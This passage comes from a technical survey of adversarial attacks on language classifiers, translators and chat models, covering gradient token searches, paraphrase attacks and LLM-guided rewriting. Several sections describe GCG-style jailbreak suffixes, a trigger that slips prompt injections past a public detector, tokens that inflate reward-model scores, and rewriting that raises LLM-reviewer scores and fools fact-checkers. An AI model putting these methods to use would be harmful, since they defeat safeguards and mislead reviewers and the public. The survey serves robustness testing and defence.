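BERT-Attack's figures are identical to those in its original paper, so they may come from different copies of BERT. On the last two datasets, the transfer attack did better than the white-box attack, a "hardness inversion" that Gilmer and colleagues treat as a warning. The transfer attack probably did better because it drew up to 1,000 texts from each distribution, while the white-box attack drew at most 100. The white-box figures are therefore not the worst case for BERT.

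Some of the successes are also doubtful. The attack penalizes losses of fluency and changes in meaning, but it can still make such changes if they lower the rest of the loss enough. In one published example, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where available. The attack changes the second sentence from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and BERT's answer changes from contradiction to entailment. The new sentence no longer clearly contradicts the first, so the original label may no longer be correct.

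GBDA can only replace tokens, not add or delete them. The chosen tokens may also change when the attacker submits them as text. In Guo and colleagues' example, "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected only about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracies include this effect.

### When the output is text

A classifier has made an error when its label is wrong. An attacker needs another goal function for a translation system, because one sentence can have many correct translations and a different input should often produce a different output.

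Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, used two. The non-overlapping goal requires the new output to differ from the old one at every position. The keyword goal requires a chosen word to appear somewhere in the output. For a keyword k, the loss is essentially

the minimum over positions t of [highest score of any other word at t − score of k at t]

If those gaps are 3.1, 0.4 and 2.2 at three positions, the loss is 0.4, and the attack concentrates on the second position, where the keyword is closest to being the model's top-scoring token. With several keywords, the attack also keeps any two from targeting the same position.

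Seq2Sick optimises the word embeddings and converts them back to real words after every step. It also adds penalties that limit the number of changed words and keep the embeddings close to those of real words. Cheng and colleagues had first tried optimising the embeddings freely and taking the nearest real words only at the end, but this failed on all 100 sentences because the optimised embeddings were too far from any word.

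Against a summarisation model, the attack achieved the non-overlapping goal on 84% to 86% of texts by changing two or three words. It inserted one keyword into the summary more than 99% of the time, but three keywords only 37% to 43% of the time. Against an English–German translation model, it inserted one keyword into the translation every time and three keywords 69.6% of the time. Inserting three keywords required changing an average of 5.3 words, in sentences that averaged 11.5 words.

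These rates are hard to interpret because the attack can change what the text means. To get "police arrest" into the summary of a report on food shortages in North Korea, the attack put "detectives" and "apprehended" into the report, so the summary partly reflected what the altered report said. Cheng and colleagues point out that only 2.2% of altered texts changed sentiment according to an online service, but a news report's meaning can change completely while its sentiment stays the same.

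Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how common this is in English–Chinese translation. When an attack inserted a word into the translation, they used a bilingual dictionary to check whether it had also inserted the English equivalent into the source. Seq2Sick succeeded on 59.2% of sentences, but 44.2% of those successes were invalid, so its valid success rate was about 33%. The rate for Targeted Flips, which removes a word from the translation, falls from 45.6% to about 15% because the attack often deleted the English word from the source too.

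A stricter goal is to make a word's translation disappear without changing that word in the source. None of its dictionary translations may remain in the output, and the altered sentence should be fluent. By these criteria, a GBDA-style attack by Wu and colleagues succeeded in 72.9% of cases against a transformer translation model, and Seq2Sick succeeded in 47.2%.

For attacks that just try to make a translation worse, Michel and colleagues proposed comparing the damage on each side. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1, and d the relative fall in the translation's quality score. The attack succeeds if

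s + d > 1

If the altered source is 85% similar to the original and the translation score falls by 40%, the total is 0.85 + 0.40 = 1.25, so the attack damaged the translation more than the source. With 50% similarity and a 30% fall, the total is 0.80 and the attack fails.

On one French–English model, unrestricted word replacement scored almost exactly 1.00 on average, nearest-neighbour replacement 0.93 and letter swapping 1.10. The automatic score counts shared character sequences, which favours letter swaps, but it matched human judgements more closely than the two other automatic scores tested.

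By 2023, reported results for attacks on translation models differed. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, inserted a keyword into more than 75% of translations and outperformed Seq2Sick. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found low success rates for its own attacks, of which letter swaps worked best. These results can both be right because the two works had different goals. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses a goal that is easier to interpret, which is to produce a translation that falls into a different class from the original. Attacks that only lowered translation quality were much less successful at this.

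### The same search on chat models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) adapted the search used in HotFlip and universal triggers to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Its method, GCG, optimises a string of tokens that the attacker adds to a request. The target is the opening of a compliant answer instead of a wrong label, which makes the attack a jailbreak.

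Many variants followed, each tested under different conditions. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open models with the same compute limit, ranking them by how low each got the loss. HotFlip came last, and GBDA was near the bottom. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, while PAL, a variant that samples candidates slightly differently, had an average rank of about 3. The ranking was similar when the targets were embedding models used for retrieval.

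RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, so comparing the two separates the value of the gradient from the value of checking real losses. RAL's average rank was about 5, level with GCG, which suggests that much of GCG's strength comes from testing many candidates. The gradient still helps, since PAL's average rank was better than RAL's by about 2, more than the 1.48 that Ben-Tov and Sharif needed for statistical significance.

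The attacks are still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed search methods that beat more than 30 earlier ones and worked on an adversarially trained model that the agents had not used in development. But success depends heavily on the target and the available computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reports one test in which GCG never succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

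Transfer is also uneven. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, produced 10,000 optimised strings for each of four open models. Some strings failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. Strings transferred better from a model that was harder to jailbreak to an easier one than in the other direction. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a string would transfer between them. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, so these patterns may not hold for the largest current systems.

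### What white-box access is good for

White-box attacks are most useful for testing open models, because anyone can download the weights and run the same search. A validated adversarial example proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it has none. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used a relaxed search similar to GBDA on models that score solutions to maths problems. With 100 added tokens, the search raised one model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, and the same tokens raised scores on a new set of problems from 0.305 to 0.924. On another model, the search lowered the score from 0.658 to 0.437 instead of raising it. That model may be robust, but the result mainly shows that this search failed, and a better one might have succeeded.

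A tester should run more than one kind of search, including some without gradients. The reinforcement-learning attack by Chen and colleagues, which uses only the model's output probabilities, reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on MNLI to about 2% or lower, compared with 7.1% for GBDA, a white-box gradient-based attack. However, Chen and colleagues set looser limits on how much the attack could change the text's meaning.

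The other main use of gradients is to build attacks on models whose weights are private. Wallace and colleagues' triggers worked on an entailment model left out of the search, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found a trigger that got most unseen prompt injections past a popular detector with public weights. A company that uses an open detector should assume that attackers can prepare such a trigger on their own copy, where the company's query limits and monitoring don't apply. For a private model, the tester should measure how well attacks transfer from several open models.

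## Rewriting a sentence to a chosen syntax

Most of the attacks described so far change characters, words or tokens at particular positions, whereas a paraphrase attack rewrites the whole sentence. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a film review that reads "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer". The paper's system rewrote it as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a classifier that had labelled the original correctly mislabelled the paraphrase.

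The paraphrase keeps eight of the nine original words but puts a different word in every position. Its edit distance from the original, meaning the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace, is nine, the same as for two nine-word sentences with no words in common. Deleting "no" reverses the meaning, but its edit distance is only one. A rule that allows at most 10% of the words to change would reject the harmless paraphrase and, in a slightly longer sentence, allow the deletion.

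An attacker or tester therefore has to define the perturbation set by meaning, which automatic scores can only estimate.

### Back-translation and replacement rules

The simplest way to paraphrase a sentence automatically is back-translation, which translates it into another language and then back. When Iyyer and colleagues did this through Czech, a review that mentioned an actor's "frailty" and "a life of corruption and ruthlessness" came back with "weakness" and "recklessness". The first substitution is harmless, but the second changes the meaning.

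Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used back-translation through Portuguese and French in a hard-label attack that looks for errors in a model. They score a paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ given x) / P(x given x))

where P is the probability that the translation systems give to a sentence when they translate x out of English and back. The division makes scores comparable between sentences. Suppose one sentence has three good paraphrases with a probability of 0.1 each, and another has a single good one with a probability of 0.3. The raw probabilities favour the second sentence's paraphrase, although it may be no better. If the original sentences also have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, all four paraphrases score 1. The attack submits paraphrases that score above a threshold, which Ribeiro and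 colleagues set using crowdworkers' judgements, until one changes the prediction.

They then turned individual successful attacks into search-and-replace rules, called SEARs (semantically equivalent adversarial rules). If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools the model, the method generates several rules that would make this change. The broadest replaces every "What" with "Which", but it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". A narrower rule makes the replacement only before a noun. The method discards rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time, according to its own score. It then builds a short list from the remaining rules by repeatedly adding the one that causes the most new errors.

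| Task | Rule | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | "?" becomes "??" | 3% |
| Questions about an image | "What" before a noun becomes "Which" | 3.9% |
| Questions about an image | "color" becomes "colour" | 2.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | "is" becomes "was" | 4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | "film" becomes "movie" | 1% |

The image model had never seen a question beginning with "Which" in training, so that rule exposed a gap in its data.

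Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write rules. These experts' rules changed 3.0% of the correct predictions on image questions and 3.3% of those on reviews, while the automatically generated rules they accepted as harmless changed 14.2% and 10.9%. But on average the experts accepted only 8.7 of the 20 generated rules for image questions, compared with 17.3 of 20 for reviews, which means that many rules that passed the automatic scoring were bad.

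In another test, crowdworkers wrote their own paraphrases to fool the models, and these differed much more from the originals than back-translated ones did. For film reviews, the average edit distance was 43.3 characters, compared with 9.0 for back-translation. One person turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point", which fooled the model where back-translation had failed. Translation systems tend to keep the input sentence's structure, so back-translation misses most of the perturbation set.

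### Searching a space of sentences

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had tried to avoid editing words altogether. They trained a generator, G, which turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter, I, which turns a sentence into such a list. They trained the system with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another learns to distinguish them from real data. For a sentence x, the attack looks for

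the z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

It draws random points near I(x), turns each into a sentence and submits it to the target. If no prediction changes, it widens the search area and tries again. This is a hard-label attack. The generator should produce only sentences like those in its training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested three classifiers on sentence pairs from SNLI. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. Changing the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog" made an LSTM classify it as following from the first. The strongest classifier failed only when the second sentence became "A man is winning a race", which has a different meaning from the original.

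Zhao and colleagues argue that edit distance is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, and measure the distance between the two lists of numbers instead. The average distance needed to change a prediction was 0.12 for the weakest classifier (62.0% accuracy) and 0.26 for the strongest (89.0%). They suggest that this distance could be used to rank models even without labelled data.

However, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that two nearby points need not have the same meaning. In a small study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the sentences that fooled the LSTM to be similar to the originals, but only 58% of those that fooled the strongest classifier. The search counts any changed prediction as a success, even if the correct answer changed too. A larger distance may mean that the model is robust, or that the attack had to change the sentence's meaning to change the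 prediction.

### How SCPN controls the syntax

Iyyer and colleagues' syntactically controlled paraphrase network, SCPN, takes a sentence and a description of the syntax that its paraphrase should have. The description comes from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and each phrase into smaller parts. "She drove home." is a sentence (S) made up of a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and a full stop. Written on one line without its words, the whole tree is

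(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

where PRP, VBD and NN stand for a pronoun, a past-tense verb and a noun. A syntactic template keeps only the top two levels, here (S(NP)(VP)(.)).

Building and using the system takes six steps:

1. **Collect paraphrases.** Iyyer and colleagues used ParaNMT-50M, a collection of more than 50 million sentence pairs. Its makers took a set of matching Czech and English sentences, translated the Czech ones into English by machine, and paired each result with the English original.
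2. **Parse both sides.** An automatic parser produces a tree for each sentence, so the pair shows how the syntax changed without anyone having to label it.
3. **Train the paraphrase network.** The network receives the first sentence and the second sentence's tree, and learns to write the second sentence. It also trains on the pairs in reverse, to offset habits of the translation system.
4. **Train a parse generator.** A user can pick a template but can't easily write out a full tree for a sentence that does not exist yet. When Iyyer and colleagues gave the paraphrase network templates alone, it often wrote short, formulaic sentences that lost the meaning. They therefore trained a second network to expand a template into a full tree, using the original sentence's tree as a guide.
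5. **Write the paraphrase.** The part of the network that writes, called the decoder, produces one piece of a word at a time, as described below.
6. **Filter the output.** The system discards a paraphrase if its n-gram overlap with the original (the share of short word sequences they have in common) is below 0.5, or if the similarity of their sentence embeddings is below 0.7.

At each position t, the decoder updates its memory h by

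hₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁; aₜ; zₜ])

The three inputs are the embedding of the previous output, a summary of the original sentence and a summary of the target tree. The decoder recomputes both summaries at each position using attention, which gives more weight to the parts that matter for the next word. This lets the decoder focus on the phrase it is writing, even when the tree, written on one line, runs to hundreds of symbols. The decoder can also copy words directly from the original sentence.

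The table shows how SCPN rewrote the sentence "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes". SBAR is a subordinate clause, SQ and SBARQ are kinds of question, MD is a modal verb such as "can", and IN is a preposition or a word such as "if".

| Template | Output |
|---|---|
| (S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)) | when the time comes, you'll be a great thief. |
| (S(NP)(IN)(NP)(NP)(VP)) | look at the time the thief comes. |
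| (SQ(MD)(SBARQ)) | can i get a good burglar when the time comes? |

The first output is a fair paraphrase that moves the final clause to the front. The second has little to do with the original, and Iyyer and colleagues cite it as a failure caused by a template that does not suit the sentence. The third is grammatical but changes the meaning from praising a burglar to asking for one.

To check that the tree really controls the output, they trained a version of the network without it. In 38.6% of cases, this version's paraphrase had the same template as the input. (The control also interests attackers who can tamper with training data, since a rare template can serve as a backdoor trigger.)

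### What the paraphrases did to two classifiers

Iyyer and colleagues attacked LSTM classifiers on two datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, many of them long and complicated. SICK contains pairs of short, simple sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether one follows from the other. The attack rewrote only the first sentence of each pair.

For each input, SCPN used ten templates drawn at random from the 20 most common in ParaNMT-50M. The comparison attack used the ten most probable back-translations through Czech. An example counted as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. Crowdworkers labelled 100 adversarial paraphrases from each attack, and validity is the share of their labels that matched the original's label. The last column is the product of the broken and validity figures.

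| Data | Attack | Examples broken | Validity | Broken × validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32.2% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 13.8% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26.3% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 16.5% |

The products only roughly estimate how many examples each attack broke with a valid paraphrase. "Broken" is measured per example, but validity is measured per paraphrase. If three paraphrases of a review fool the classifier, only one has to keep the review's label for the review to count as validly broken, so the product may be too low. With samples of 100, the nine-point difference in validity on SST could also be chance. SCPN's lead doesn't depend on that difference, because it broke twice as many SST examples.

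The percentages in the "broken" column appear to be shares of all the examples, including those the classifier already got wrong. If the classifier's accuracy on the full set of examples was close to its 83.1% on the SST test set, SCPN's attack success rate was about 50% before correction for validity.

SCPN chose templates and wrote paraphrases without feedback from the target. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive the classifiers were to ordinary changes in syntax, more than how badly a determined attacker could make them perform. Such an attacker could try all 20 templates, look for rarer ones, or use the classifier's output to guide the rewriting. Iyyer and colleagues suggest using the target's response to select templates in future work. Even without feedback, the attack gets more than one attempt per example, since an example counts as broken if any of its ten paraphrases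 causes an error.

SCPN also often failed to produce the requested syntax. Its parse generator followed the template 99.9% of the time, but the paraphrase matched the template only 51.6% of the time. When SCPN was given the real parse tree of a known paraphrase instead of a generated one, the figure was 64.5%. Exact matching is a strict test, and many of the misses were off by a single phrase. Even so, a model's error on an SCPN paraphrase doesn't prove that the chosen template caused the error.

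Some paraphrases also lose part of the sentence. In one example, the speaker asks for water, complains of dry lips and promises to try to tell the listener something. SCPN dropped the promise because the template had room for only two clauses. Losing a clause from a review could remove the words that decide its label. In a separate test on general sentences, crowdworkers judged that 18.3% of SCPN's outputs were not paraphrases, even after filtering, compared with 17.7% for back-translation. Control over syntax therefore did not make the paraphrases noticeably worse.

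### Training on paraphrases

Developers can use the same systems to write extra training examples, each with the original's label. When Iyyer and colleagues added SCPN's paraphrases to the training data, the share of examples that SCPN could break fell from 41.8% to 31.4% on SST and from 33.8% to 19.8% on SICK. Accuracy on unaltered test sentences hardly changed. Adding back-translations to the SST data barely reduced the share of examples that back-translation could break, from 20.2% to 20.0%.

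The attack after retraining used the same templates as the new training examples, so the result shows robustness only to familiar templates. Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a larger set suited to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues' retraining has the same limitation, because they did not test the models on new rules. After they applied the accepted rules to the training data, the error rate on inputs altered by those rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about images and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews.

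Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, came closer to an independent test by using different paraphrase systems for training and attack. They generated four paraphrases of each training example with their own system, SynPG, and attacked with five SCPN paraphrases of each test example.

| Task | Accuracy, before → after | Examples broken, before → after |
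|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.9% → 88.9% | 46.7% → 39.6% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 84.1% → 80.1% | 52.8% → 35.5% |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 63.2% → 60.7% | 58.3% → 33.9% |

On SST-2, the error rate on ordinary reviews rose from 8.1% to 11.1%. Huang and Chang call the loss of accuracy slight, but a company whose users rarely try to fool the classifier might not accept it. The table also gives no validity figures, so some of the paraphrases counted as successful attacks may have changed the correct label.

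### Better control, and better templates

SCPN's successors mostly tried to reduce its need for paired training data or to match the template to the sentence. SynPG learns from ordinary sentences, without paraphrase pairs. In training, it receives a sentence's words without their order, together with the sentence's tree, and has to reconstruct the sentence. To paraphrase, it receives the same words and a different tree. This forces the network to use the tree, but "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" give it the same input, so it can only guess who chased whom from what it has learned about dogs and cats. Crowdworkers judged that 76.3% of its filtered outputs were paraphrases, but only 28.9% were grammatical paraphrases that also followed the target tree, compared with 11.0% for back-translation.

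*AESOP* (Sun, Ma and Peng, 2021) deals with unsuitable templates by choosing templates separately for each sentence. It finds trees in its training data that resemble the sentence's own tree, then picks target templates at random, favouring those used most often in paraphrases of sentences with such trees. BART, a pretrained language model, generates the paraphrases.

Sun and colleagues asked people whether the paraphrases were valid. The table gives the share they judged valid when each system used ten templates per sentence.

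| System | Templates | Quora questions | ParaNMT sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | fixed | 33.0% | 17.4% |
| AESOP | the same fixed set | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| AESOP | chosen for the sentence | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Most of the improvement over SCPN appears even with the fixed templates, so it comes from the stronger paraphrase model. Choosing templates helped much more on the ParaNMT sentences than on the questions. Sun and colleagues also had crowdworkers check and label adversarial paraphrases from AESOP, producing two test sets that were difficult for classifiers of the time. In *Syntactically Robust Training on Partially-Observed Data for Open Information Extraction* (2023), another group used AESOP to vary the training sentences of a system that extracts facts from text.

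A user can also specify the syntax with an example sentence, as in *Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar* (2019), or choose how much of the syntax tree to impose, as in *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases* (2020). *PIP* (Wan, Huang and Chang, 2023) adapts a pretrained model to follow trees by training about a tenth as many parameters as usual. *ParaAMR* (2023) provides a dataset with several syntactically different paraphrases of each sentence, which helps SCPN-style models learn how trees and words correspond.

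### Asking a language model for a parse

Large language models can paraphrase fluently without special training, but early ones were poor at following a syntax tree. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023), AESOP, built on a model with 140 million parameters, beat ChatGPT on meaning and syntax, even when ChatGPT's prompt contained five worked examples. ChatGPT did better when imitating an example sentence than when following a written tree.

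Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, gave GPT-4 full syntax trees with the words removed and asked it to fill them in. Its sentences exactly matched the tree 17.6% of the time, or 19.5% with five examples in the prompt. Often it added a word, as when it wrote "There is clearly a big problem" for a tree with no adjective. Even when the prompt included a sentence with exactly the right tree, which GPT-4 could have copied, the match rate was only 31.8%.

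Xefteri and colleagues' own method controls a smaller model as it writes. It develops several partial sentences at once, uses a parser-like model to estimate how well each one fits the tree so far, and replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. This raised the average overlap between the requested and actual trees from 35 to about 93 out of 100 for Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. The method needs the whole tree, so it can't work from a template. Xefteri and colleagues also had the models write new sentences, not paraphrases, so an attacker would still have to add a way to preserve the meaning. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024) handles both syntax and meaning by checking each attempt with a parser and a paraphrase classifier, then telling the language model what was wrong.

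GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. An attacker also has little need for an exact match to the chosen syntax, since any valid paraphrase that fools the target is enough. Precise control matters more to a tester who wants to know which constructions cause errors.

### Sensitivity to syntax in newer models

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large language models depend on syntax. In this paper, a "template" is a common sequence of parts of speech, not the top of a parse tree. In the main example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?". It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

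In their first experiment, they trained OLMo-2 models further on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as a country or a genre, its own template. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, then completed 94% of the facts correctly in the expected template and 40% in a template from another kind of fact. When they replaced words in the expected template with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. Models can therefore learn to rely on syntax so heavily that they ignore meaning. But ordinary data is much more varied than this training data, which tied each kind of fact to a single template.

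The second experiment tested existing models, including GPT-4o, by rewording the instructions for standard tasks. On a sentiment task with synonyms in the instruction, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% for "in-domain" templates and 36% for "cross-domain" ones. Shaib and colleagues read such gaps as signs that a model associates a task with particular syntax. They caution that they don't know whether GPT-4o saw these templates in training, and they did not test reasoning models.

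The way they formed the two groups is a bigger problem. A template counted as in-domain for an input if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. They also left out inputs that the model got right with every template. A model would probably do worse on the cross-domain group even if syntax had no effect, because that group consists of cases it has already failed. The first experiment is better evidence because the researchers assigned the templates themselves.

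A more direct test would repeat Iyyer and colleagues' experiment on a current model and add a control group. For each text, the tester would collect ten paraphrases that keep the original syntactic template and ten that change it. People would then check that every paraphrase keeps the correct label. If both groups cause the same number of errors, the model is reacting to new wording rather than syntax. A language model could write the paraphrases without having to follow a given parse tree, because a parser can sort them afterward.

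## Rewriting with a language model and feedback from the target

SCPN wrote its paraphrases without feedback from the target. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) tested SCPN and seven other attacks on misinformation classifiers. SCPN changed the classifiers' decisions on 41% to 82% of texts, depending on the task, but it kept so little of the meaning that it came last on every task. Newer attacks paraphrase with a general-purpose language model, which preserves meaning much better, and use the target's answers to guide the rewriting.

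### The loop and its filters

Most of these attacks repeat four steps:

1. A language model proposes one or more paraphrases of the text.
2. Filters reject any that read badly or whose meaning has drifted.
3. The attacker submits the rest to the target and records its score or decision.
4. The language model receives the earlier paraphrases along with their results, and proposes new ones.

The loop ends when a paraphrase succeeds or the query budget runs out. The attacker doesn't retrain the language model, so everything the attack has learned about the target is in the prompt. Each new paraphrase x′ is a sample from

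M(x′ given x, (x′₁, s₁), …, (x′ₜ, sₜ))

where M is the language model, x is the original text and sᵢ is the target's response to paraphrase i. The filters usually include conditions like these:

sim(x, x′) ≥ τ  and  PPL(x′) ≤ α · PPL(x)

Here sim is an automatic similarity score and PPL is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If every token in a text had a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) measures similarity with BERTScore and sets τ to 0.85 and α to 1.2. If the original text has a perplexity of 20, its paraphrase can therefore have a perplexity of at most 24.

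*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses two similarity scores but no perplexity limit. Instead, GPT-4o checks that the rewrite keeps the central claim, and a smaller version of GPT-4o checks that the text is coherent. The BERTScore threshold is 0.77, which isn't necessarily looser than Kaneko's, because the paper rescales the score.

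A language model asked to paraphrase a text often changes far more than an attack needs. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore breaks each paraphrase into separate changes. In the paper's example, a model rewrites "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The attack can apply these three changes alone or together. It keeps the five versions that most reduce the target's probability for the original label, and adds further changes to those. When no changes are left, the language model paraphrases the best version so far.

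Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text because social media sites reportedly accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. The table shows how often three attacks changed a BERT classifier's decision, with the average similarity in meaning (from 0 to 1) in brackets.

| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | Whole paraphrases | Separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% (0.72) | 56.3% (0.54) | 38.7% (0.71) |
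| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% (0.76) | 64.4% (0.73) | 44.4% (0.82) |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% (0.53) | 17.1% (0.69) | 14.2% (0.87) |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% | 30.0% (0.90) | 18.5% (0.94) |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it ran out of queries while still ranking the words. Paraphrasing the whole text changed the most decisions, but on every task it kept less of the meaning than making separate changes did. Paraphrasing has an advantage only when the query budget is small. At 250 queries, BeamAttack, a word-replacement attack, overtook both versions.

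### Raising a paper's score

The author in the earlier threat-model example could submit a paper only once and saw no score beforehand. Kaneko's attack assumes far more access. It rewrites only the abstract, puts it back into the paper and asks a language model for a review. In each of 32 steps, it writes eight paraphrases and has each one scored eight times, because a single score is too coarse to guide the search. This takes about 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 reviewer calls per paper. At the end, it keeps the abstract with the highest average score.

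The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4, which followed the official reviewing instructions of five conferences. Kaneko collected 128 manuscripts for each conference. The attackers were the same three models and two open models, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The table gives average scores for four of the conferences.

| Conference | Scale | Original | Plain paraphrase | Attack with Qwen 3 | Attack with Sonnet 4 |
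|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Kaneko ran the commercial attackers twice, once with the whole paper and once with only the abstract, and the Sonnet 4 column shows the lower result. According to the table's caption, the attackers did better with only the abstract, but according to Kaneko's text, they did better with the whole paper. The text is probably right, because the open models never received the whole paper and their results are in the lower-scoring column.

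The way the manuscripts were selected could make the rise look larger than it is. The conferences had not accepted any of them, and Kaneko kept only those that the automated reviewers had scored below half the maximum. When scores are noisy, a group chosen for low scores includes some papers that scored low by chance, and these will tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changes a word. This could explain some or all of the 0.2 to 0.5 points that plain paraphrasing added. The rise over plain paraphrase, 1.3 to 2.0 points with Sonnet 4, is therefore a safer measure than the rise over the original. Because of the selection, it is also unclear how much the attack would help a good paper, which has less room to improve.

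Another problem is that the attack picks the highest of about 256 noisy averages. If one paper's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point from review to review, an average of eight scores has a standard deviation of about 0.35. The highest of 256 such averages will typically be a full point above the middle, even if all the abstracts are equally good. Kaneko reports averages over three reviewer runs, which would remove this bias if they were done after the search had selected an abstract. The plain-paraphrase baseline generated as many paraphrases as the attack, but Kaneko doesn't say whether it also kept the best-scoring one. If it didn't, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of choosing the best of many tries.

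The transfer results help show how much of the gain was luck, because luck with one reviewer shouldn't carry over to another. Averaged over the five conferences, the original papers scored 2.7. The optimised abstracts scored 4.2 to 4.5 on the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 on the others, so about a third to three-fifths of the rise remained when the reviewer changed. The smallest gain on the other reviewers, 0.5 points, is hardly more than plain paraphrasing achieved, while the largest, 1.1 points, is clearly more. These gains are the relevant ones for an author who doesn't know which model a conference uses.

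The written reviews hardly became more positive as the scores rose, so a conference might look for reviews whose score and text do not match. Paraphrasing the abstract again before review also removed part of the gain in score. Paraphrasing worked less well when the defender did not know which paragraph the author had altered and chose paragraphs at random.

### Ten tries against a fact-checker

Bethany and colleagues tested a much more restricted attack on four fact-checking pipelines, which look up evidence about a claim and then compare the claim with it. The attacker saw only "true" or "false" and could submit at most ten versions of each claim. One copy of GPT-4o rewrote the claim, and another used the failed attempts to revise the first one's instructions. The claims were 500 political statements, about 85% of them false.

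ICL and Verifact combine Google searches with a language model, and Perplexity is a commercial model with live web search. ClaimBuster is an older system that finds evidence by matching words. Apart from the first row, the table gives attack success rates.

| | ICL | Verifact | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 71.20% | 82.40% | 86.20% | 61.00% |
| Best token-level attack, built on a substitute | 3.90% | 2.18% | 1.16% | 26.56% |
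| Rewriting without revised instructions | 20.11% | 35.92% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| Rewriting with revised instructions | 30.35% | 40.34% | 19.95% | 97.02% |
| The same, after the defence | 10.57% | 20.77% | 10.43% | 58.28% |

Bethany and colleagues' 97.02% success rate against ClaimBuster counts "not enough information" as a wrong answer. ClaimBuster often gave that answer when a rewrite no longer matched the words in its evidence, so many of these successes kept it from reaching a verdict but did not make it rate a false claim as true. Such successes may be of little use to someone trying to get a false claim approved.

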